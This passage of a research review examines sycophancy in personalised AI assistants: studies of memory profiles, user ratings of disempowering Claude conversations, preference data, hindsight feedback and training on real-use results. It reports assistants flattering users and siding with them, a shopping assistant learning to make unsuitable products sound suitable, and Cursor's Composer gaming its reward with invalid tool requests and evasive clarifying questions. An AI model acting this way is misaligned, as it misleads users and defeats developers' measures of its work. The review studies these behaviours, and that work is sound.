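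More control over how an assistant behaves helps people whose tastes differ from the default. It does less to reduce sycophancy, because someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to choose a blunter personality. But users who know they like being agreed with too much can use custom instructions to ask the assistant to challenge them, a wish that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might never reveal.

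OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither post reports results from removing the changes one at a time. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### How users rated potentially disempowering conversations

A larger study looked at approval in ordinary use. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could disempower the user in one of three ways:

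- Reality distortion leaves the user with false beliefs, for instance when Claude confirms a conspiracy theory.
- Value judgement distortion replaces the user's own judgement of what matters, for instance when Claude declares a partner "toxic".
- Action distortion leads the user to act against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude wrote and that doesn't reflect what they think.

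The researchers usually couldn't see what people did after a conversation, so they mainly measured the potential for these outcomes. Severe potential was rare. Anthropic's summary of the study gives rates of about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. The overall rate of disempowerment potential was close to zero in conversations about software but about 9.5% in those about relationships and lifestyle.

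The researchers analysed a separate set of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the baseline.

When a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted, approval fell below the baseline for value judgement and action distortion. Some users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". For reality distortion, approval stayed high even among people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

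This is some of the best evidence that real users approve of answers that may harm them. It also suggests that users recognize only some mistakes after seeing the results. For example, a person who has come to believe a conspiracy theory will judge the conversation by that belief, and so may not see the mistake.

The comparison has several weaknesses. People who press the rating buttons may differ from other users, and they tend to rate conversations that went especially well or badly. Topic may also explain part of the difference, if people rate personal conversations more generously than failed requests for code. The low ratings after people had acted on advice may partly reflect how the researchers found these cases, because expressing regret is one of the clearest signs that someone followed the advice.

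Users also often asked Claude to tell them what to do or to write messages for them, and they rarely objected to the answer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer. In that case, a per-user model trained on these ratings would learn to make more decisions for the users who defer most readily.

The researchers also tested a preference model (also called a reward model) trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly. On artificial prompts, it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher. This was a pooled model, so its errors did not come from fitting individual users.

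### What happens when a model reads a user's history

Jain and colleagues compared an assistant's answers to the same requests with and without personal information about the user. The GPT-4o episode and the ratings of Claude included no such comparison, so they can't show what effect that information has. In the study, 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 messages each.

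The researchers then took ten conflicts from the Reddit forum that Cheng and colleagues also used, choosing ones where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They rewrote the conflicts as questions that any student might ask, each ending with some version of "Was I wrong?" Five models answered the questions with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile summarising that history. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

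| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with conversation history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it was drawn from. The amount of information can't explain this, since the profile contained less than the conversations did. The researchers presented the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. A model told to personalise its advice may respond by siding with the user.

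When the researchers replaced the student's history with unrelated conversations about facts and writing tasks, sycophancy still rose, by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of a real history's effect on these models may therefore come from having a long text in the prompt.

The exact figures are less certain than they look. The regression allows the effect to vary with gender and politics, so its main estimates describe participants who were neither men nor liberals, and only eight of the 38 fit that description. The effects for other participants weren't significantly different. The researchers also excluded 38% of the real histories for Llama because those histories made the model produce nonsense.

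In a second test, students read explanations of policies on ten political topics, such as taxes and immigration, and rated how closely each one reflected their own views. Giving the model a student's history brought the explanations closer to the student's views only when the model could infer those views accurately, and then by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. On average, the history did not bring them closer. The model was adapting to the individual here, whereas its siding with people in personal conflicts did not depend on how well it understood their personality.

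### Whose profile is it?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether the information has to be about the right person. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a questionable claim by a particular invented user. They varied what 14 models read before each message and counted how often the models failed to challenge a claim they should have.

| What the model read before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
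|---|---|
| The user's profile, directly before the message | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The user's profile, then a long series of maths and science questions | +2.42 |
| A long conversation with an invented user, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| The maths and science questions alone | −1.45 |

The user's own profile had the largest effect, but the effect shrank when a long text separated the profile from the message. Conversations raised agreement even when they came from a different invented user, so some of the increase does not come from learning about the individual. It may come from the personal tone of the conversation.

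The matching profile may work partly by making a claim seem more credible. If a profile describes an experienced gardener, it is some evidence that the person's claims about soil are correct. The researchers wrote each message for a particular user, so the profile would often support the claim in this way.

The effect was positive for all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The small effects at the low end, along with GPT 5.1's steady results in the study of students, suggest that developers can build assistants that read a profile without becoming much more agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call their test a stress test, and it doesn't estimate how often assistants agree inappropriately in ordinary use.

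Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, took 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic answers and asked each again under 20 different personal contexts. They classified 5.5% of cases as specific to a profile, compared with 57.8% that reflected a general tendency. Yet when they reversed the preference stated in a profile, 94.8% of the answers switched sides.

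These seemingly conflicting results are consistent if the model tends to agree with any user and uses the profile only to infer what that user thinks. Better information about a user would then help the model match the user's opinions more accurately, without making its agreement any more justified.

It is harder to say how much of this is harmful. In the tests of opinions, Wang and colleagues had a language model score how far each answer had moved from a general answer towards the user's preferences, so useful adaptation could also count as sycophancy. Someone who asks which of two holidays to take, for example, presumably wants their preferences to affect the answer.

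Another part of the study came closer to measuring helpfulness. The researchers combined 50 invented users with 100 requests for advice and had a language model identify which options would be useful to each user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87% of the useful options without a profile but only 34% with one, and the share fell for all 13 models in the study. This doesn't show that the shorter lists were worse, since they may have contained the best options and nobody acted on the advice. But some of the omissions varied with the user's age, gender or health, even though the language model had judged the omitted options useful for that user.

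Prompting models to first check whether they needed the personal information almost eliminated irrelevant references to the user in some models, but only partly reduced sycophancy. On a scale where 100 means no sycophancy, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from about 15 to 34, compared with almost 100 without personal information.

### Advice, moral judgement and debate

Personal information can also make a model less accepting of what the user says. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models by adding randomly chosen descriptions of invented users to requests. A language model then compared each personalised answer with an answer to the same request without a description. A result of 50% means the description made no difference.

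| Personalised answer showed more of this | Open-ended advice | Moral judgement | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% | – |
| Hedging or deference | 70.0% | 68.3% | – |
| Acceptance of how the user framed the problem | 26.8% | 50.9% | – |
| Openness to the user's position | – | – | 70.4% |

When giving open-ended advice, the models became warmer and more tentative, but they also challenged the user's view of the problem more often. In moral judgements, they became warmer without changing how much blame they assigned. In debates, they became more open to the user's position. Kelley and Riedl attribute these differences to the model's role, arguing that personal information helps an adviser diagnose the problem but encourages a peer to preserve the relationship.

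That explanation is plausible, but the three kinds of task differ in more than the model's role. The greater independence in advice also may not be an improvement, because challenging someone's view of a problem helps only if the new view is better. The questions came from real people on Reddit, but the user descriptions were random, so a model that reinterpreted a question to fit the described personality was relying on traits the person asking might not have had.

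Kelley and Riedl's result for moral judgement contrasts with Jain and colleagues' finding that memory profiles made three models much more likely to side with users in the same kind of conflict. The studies used different models and measures. But Kelley and Riedl did not tell the models how to use the description, which supports the suspicion that the instruction to personalise caused much of the increase Jain and colleagues found.

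Kelley and Riedl also had one model defend a position for ten rounds against another model playing the user. Giving the defender a description of the user did not make it significantly more likely to give in. The defender gave in more often when the simulated user argued from detailed personal experience, and when it had to protect the user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against an immediate preference, such as extreme workouts. A user who argues for what they want now with enough personal detail may therefore talk an assistant out of better advice, whether or not the assistant has a memory.

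### How strongly preference data reward agreement

If people consistently prefer agreement, training on their choices would explain why models tend to agree with users even without a user profile. The three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined give only weak evidence of such a preference. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable, and the gaps in favour of the more agreeable answer were small. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment.

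Some of this preference is justified, because an assistant should agree with valid factual claims. When users made such claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The stakes had no consistent effect. As they rose from low to high, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

This weakens the simple explanation that training makes models flatter people because people like flattery, but preference data may still contribute. In Chatbot Arena, the gap was much larger for wrong moral and interpersonal claims, and Sharma and colleagues found the most disempowerment potential in this kind of conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that a model could learn from many cases of justified agreement that agreement in general is rewarded. Reinforcement learning can also amplify a weak preference by repeatedly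 favouring the higher-scoring answer, as the increase in sycophancy after preference training in PRISM-X suggests.

Assistants can also learn to agree inappropriately when developers use language models as judges during training, with written criteria for a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write such criteria for 20 desirable qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. The criteria for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small Llama model trained to show these qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite qualities. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the effect went in both directions. Replacing users' choices with an automated judge can therefore still encourage inappropriate agreement if the judge's criteria reward agreement as support.

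### The missing test of per-user reward models

None of these studies tested a reward model fitted to an individual user. The GPT-4o update pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from all users, and the people who rated Claude were using an assistant that had not learned from their own ratings. The controlled tests changed the model's prompt but not its training, so they are good evidence about profiles and memory in the prompt, but only indirect evidence about methods such as P-DPO that learn from a user's choices.

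A per-user reward model could be worse than a profile in the prompt. A profile gives the assistant opinions to agree with, but a reward model could also strengthen the assistant's tendency to agree, most of all for users who usually pick responses that agree with them.

A personal reward model could also benefit some users. In Community Alignment, annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when a user's moral claim was wrong. If a user regularly picks answers that correct them, and that preference is stable enough to learn, their own reward model could make the assistant franker than a pooled one would.

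Researchers could test this by having independent experts check people's claims, then giving each claim to that person's own model, a pooled model and a stranger's model. If people's own models agreed with more false claims than the other two did, the likely cause would be that those models had learned from their users' picks. The researchers would also need to report results separately for people who had tended to pick agreement and people who had tended to pick correction, because an average could hide opposite effects in the two groups.

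## Training on results or on considered judgement instead of first choices

A model trained on someone's picks copies their mistakes along with their tastes. A personal model that aimed at benefit would have to predict what happens once the user acts on an output. For a task that either succeeds or fails, it would need to learn

benefit of A over B for user i = P(user i succeeds with A) − P(user i succeeds with B)

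The training methods would hardly have to change, because they work with any label that marks one output as better. Getting the labels is harder, because each use tests only one of the two outputs.

### Three alternatives to first choices

Balepur and colleagues concluded from Planorama that training needs feedback from real use. Developers can measure results directly, ask users to judge once they know the consequences, or ask what users would want on reflection.

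| Signal | Example | Error it can correct | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of use | Whether a student passes an exam without help | Liking outputs that don't work | Anything outside the measure, such as enjoyment |
| Judgement in hindsight | A rating of travel advice after booking the trip | Wrong expectations | Mistakes the user never discovers |
| Wishes on reflection | Articles a person would ideally want to read | Giving in to temptation | Wrong beliefs about what works |

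Asking people about their ideals would be enough to help the party guest who hopes the host will take the chips away. It would do little for Planorama's users, who already wanted to solve the problem but misjudged which plan would help them solve it.

### Judging advice after seeing the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested hindsight feedback, mainly on shopping assistants. They argue that a rating given straight after a conversation depends on what the person expects to happen, which the assistant's answers influence. An assistant can then earn a high rating by making an unsuitable product sound suitable. It can't do this if raters first see how the purchase turned out.

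Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so the method simulates them:

1. A simulated customer with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see a table of their features and the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A language model simulates the outcome, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K.
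4. The simulated customer compares this service with another and picks the better one. These picks train the assistant.

For comparison, the researchers trained another assistant on picks made before the outcome was known. As training went on, simulated customers became more satisfied, but the value of their purchases fell.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, gave them requirements to shop for, and randomly assigned them to one assistant or the other. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement and had the chance to return it. The score for purchase value is −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

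| Measure | Trained on immediate picks | Trained on hindsight picks |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either assistant.

Hindsight was unusually easy to provide in this task because one fact determined whether a product was suitable, and the researchers had a complete table of the facts. Liang and colleagues point out that an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no incentive to mislead people, because what the assistant says doesn't affect the simulated outcome. But errors in the simulation about which products are suitable would still train the assistant to recommend the wrong ones.

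The training signal was pooled, and none of the choices in it came from real people. Participants also shopped to meet requirements they were given, so their own tastes hardly mattered. The experiment is therefore evidence that better feedback can correct a misjudgement that most people share, even without a model of each user.

Researchers can also collect hindsight from real users. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that asks people to rate a conversation with an assistant when it ends. If the extension later detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks, producing 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. When people revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered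 it, and they attributed the changes to checking other sources and revisiting their options.

The study had eight participants, the change in trust barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), and the researchers call their findings exploratory. The records are specific to each person, but nobody has trained a model on them. Judgements made in hindsight also depend on users finding out what went wrong. Approval stayed high among the Claude users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs.

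### Recommending what people would ideally want to read

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of reflective wishes. In it, 898 people said how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers used the answers to train two sets of models, one for each kind of preference. The models then used a new person's reactions to 42 of the articles to predict which of the other ten that person would most want to read.

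In the main experiment, 6,488 new people were each recommended one article, selected to match their predicted actual preference, to match their predicted ideal preference, or at random. Everyone then read the article, whether or not they had chosen to. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of prediction led to different articles. Ratings are on a seven-point scale.

| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
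|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Rated the recommendation helpful, before reading | 3.83 | 4.32 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People rated the ideal recommendations as more helpful before reading anything, even though they were less likely to choose them. Some of the gap between preference and helpfulness may therefore disappear if developers ask users a different question, as the four-week trial of friendlier and colder assistants also suggested. Morewedge (2024), in *Why Algorithm-Generated Recommendations Fall Short*, argues that recommendations based on clicks and purchases reproduce human biases, so organisations should account for those biases when measuring preferences.

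Khambatta and colleagues measured how people felt about a single article, though. Their ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips than a story about a paternity scandal, but they didn't check whether the tips improved anyone's finances. People may also feel better off after reading something because they think they should.

This signal was partly personal, because the models learned from other people and then used each reader's own reactions to choose an article. The researchers confirmed that personalised predictions were more accurate than non-personalised ones. But comparing the chosen article with a random one is a weak test of whether personalisation helped readers. If most people would ideally prefer finance tips to gossip, giving everyone the article with the highest average ideal rating might have produced most of the gain.

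### Training on what happens in real use

Software suits training on results because programmers soon find out whether code is any good. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the maker of the code editor Cursor trains its programming model, Composer, on customers' reactions. The company collects reactions to the current version, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases the new version in about five hours. In a randomised comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

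Code that stays in a program may still be faulty, but in the RealHumanEval study, how often programmers kept suggestions was a better guide to their speed than how often they accepted them. Jackson and colleagues pool the signal across users. Even with billions of tokens of user interactions in each cycle, they describe it as noisy and say progress takes large batches, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to train on one customer's reactions. The team is exploring versions for particular organisations instead.

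Measures based on use can also reward the wrong behaviour. The company originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer therefore began making invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a low score. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. The company noticed both problems and changed the scoring.

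Tutoring has a better measure, since students can take an exam without help. The strongest evidence for personalising towards results comes from *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools and randomly assigned students to a fixed or personalised sequence of practice problems. Both groups had the same teaching material and the same chatbot.

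For each student, the algorithm estimated how well they could do at the start of a topic, how well they could eventually do, and how fast they were learning. It updated these estimates from the number of serious attempts a problem took and the quality of the student's conversations with the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of problems and gave the student the first problem in the best sequence.

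Among the 770 students analysed, those with personalised sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (±0.13) on a written exam without AI, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The gain was 0.215 standard deviations among beginners and only 0.008 among students who already knew some Python. But the difference between these gains has a margin of error of about 0.27, calculated from the reported p-values, so it may be due to chance.

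The algorithm personalised each student's sequence of problems based on their work, which it interpreted using data from a pilot study. It didn't use their preferences among problems, so this is personalisation without a preference model. The trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from fitting the sequence to the individual, because no student received a sequence chosen for somebody else. Students with personalised sequences also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that this doesn't explain the gain, but their evidence comes from 28 students in the pilot.

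*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a different kind of personalisation and found that adding explanations of each student's own errors to generic explanations did not measurably improve learning. Students did learn more with a tutor that stepped in after each error and used questions to guide them to the right answer, but they also spent nearly twice as long practising. Such a tutor responds to what the student has just done and needs no lasting record of the student's preferences.

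*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 papers on AI tutoring and found that only ten measured whether people learned anything, and only one tested whether learning lasted or transferred to new material. The paper also describes a trade-off in training. Frequent feedback, such as whether the student solves the current problem, can reward a tutor for giving away the solution, while delayed results are a closer measure of learning but much noisier.

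Simulated students are a cheaper substitute. *StudentSim* (2026) trains a simulator on real learners' data, then rewards a tutor by how much the simulated student's answer improves after the tutor's guidance. This reward is again a pooled signal. As with the simulated users in PRISM-X, a simulation can be right about people on average but wrong about a particular person.

### Why one person's results are so scarce

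Suppose a user succeeds 50% of the time with one kind of output and 60% with another. To detect this difference with 80% power, meaning four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of times the user must try each kind is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)²

or about 385. That makes 770 uses in total, which would take someone with two suitable tasks every weekday about a year and a half. By then, their skills and the assistant would both have changed.

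| Success rates with the two outputs | Uses of each output needed |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 91 |
| 50% and 90% | 17 |

Planorama's 35 or so attempts per user would be enough only for the last row.

A developer who can accept being wrong sometimes can act sooner. In the 50–60 example, after 50 uses of each output, the one with more successes is the better one about 84% of the time. That may be accurate enough for choosing how to lay out a recipe, but not for choosing how to explain a medicine.

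Pooling similar users reduces how many uses each person must supply. If 77 beginners each use both kinds of output five times, they provide 385 results for each kind. These results show which kind works better for beginners on average, but not whether beginners need something different from everyone else. If one kind of output helps beginners by ten points and makes no difference to experienced users, showing that the groups differ takes about 780 uses of each kind in each group, or more than 3,100 in total.

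Developers can also combine a user's own results with the group's. The best weight to give the user's own results is

V / (V + 0.49 / n)

where V is the variance across users in how much one output helps more than the other, and 0.49 is the sum in brackets from the sample-size formula. If benefits vary between users with a standard deviation of ten points, V is 0.01. The user's own results then get 17% of the weight after ten uses of each output and 50% after 49. This resembles the earlier blend of pooled and personal choice scores, but more results bring the estimate closer to the real benefit, while more choices only measure benefit and misjudgement together. Nobody seems to know how large V is for the outputs of AI assistants.

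Modelling skill and task difficulty also helps, because it accounts for some of the variation in success. If it explains a quarter of that variation, the required number falls by about a quarter, from 385 to 289. Planorama's formula already separates skill from difficulty. To estimate what suits each person, it would also need a term for how much a user gains from a feature that many outputs share, such as worked examples. Results from different tasks would then all count towards the same estimate.

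Training on results works only if users are given outputs at random. People may ask for detailed instructions mainly when a task is hard, which would make detail appear to cause failure. An assistant could avoid this by choosing at random between two reasonable outputs for some requests and recording the result. For effects that build up, such as learning or dependence, researchers would have to randomly assign each person, or each long period, to one type of output, because the effect of one output would carry over to the next task.

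### Who decides what counts as benefit?

To measure results, someone has to decide which results matter. The Taipei chatbot was told not to give answers until students had made a substantial effort, which suits a student who wants to pass the exam but not one who wants to finish the homework quickly. A programmer may likewise want working code right away or want to understand it. A developer who trains only on speed, or only on learning, makes that choice for all of these users. This supports the warning from Balepur and colleagues that training on results alone could become paternalistic.

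People also tend to measure what is easy to record. An AI tutor trained on exam scores could raise a student's scores while making the student dislike the subject, and the scores would not show it. A user who picks a slower but more enjoyable explanation may have understood the trade-off.

Defenders of training on results can reply that choice-based training isn't neutral either, because it treats an impulsive pick as the user's considered aim. Training on results can also let users set the aim, so that the assistant measures learning for someone who says they want to learn and time for someone who wants to save it. Khambatta and colleagues similarly argue that nudges usually require somebody else to decide what is best for people, whereas a system that learns each person's ideals could work towards that person's own idea of a better life.

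That answers much of the objection, provided users can change the aim and overrule the assistant, since a user who wants help with learning one day may just need an answer the next.

In matters of taste, there is usually no result to check the user's opinion against. For example, wanting an assistant to ask before it acts is not an error that data on results could correct. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), people who compared assistants' responses often cared about the same things, such as timing, communication style and whether the assistant asked before acting, but had different preferences about them. Participants chose the personalised response in 62% of comparisons.

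It would therefore be sensible to train the substance of an assistant's answers on results and their style on preferences. For example, an assistant would teach the method of solving a fraction problem that produces the best results, and explain it in a chatty or formal style depending on what the student prefers. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which tests tutoring styles on simulated students, warns that the style a student prefers may not best support learning. It recommends combining preferences with measures of learning and letting students see and change their tutor's personality.

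It isn't always obvious whether a feature is style or substance. The number of steps in a plan looks like a matter of style, but it could affect whether people succeed. Developers can test for such an effect by varying the feature at random. Planorama found no sign that shorter plans were less helpful, so assistants can give them to users who like them.

When a style does affect results, the user's preference should still count. An assistant could start with the version that works better, explain why, and let the user switch. This gives up some measured benefit, but that seems worth it to leave people in charge of how they are helped. The argument is weaker when the user's choice can harm others. If an assistant always takes the user's side in a quarrel, the other person may suffer for it and can't change the assistant's settings.

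### Results that are slow, private or disputed

For many requests, results arrive too late to be much use in training. A career change may take years to judge, and the person will never know how the alternative would have gone. Finding out what happened also means following people after the conversation ends. BITE monitors browsing and email to connect advice with its outcome, although it keeps the browsing history on the user's computer unless they agree to share it. Some users would reasonably refuse, and those who agree may not be typical.

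Emotional support is harder still, because people disagree about what a good result is. According to *What Users Cannot See* (2026), friend-style replies endorse the user's view more often, while therapist-style replies more often offer a new perspective on the problem. Ordinary people often disagreed about which replies endorsed the user, and their helpfulness ratings did not necessarily reflect the difference. Experts could label these behaviours more reliably, but whether someone needs endorsement or a new perspective isn't purely a question for experts. A developer could at least tell users which approach the assistant tends to take and let them ask for the other.
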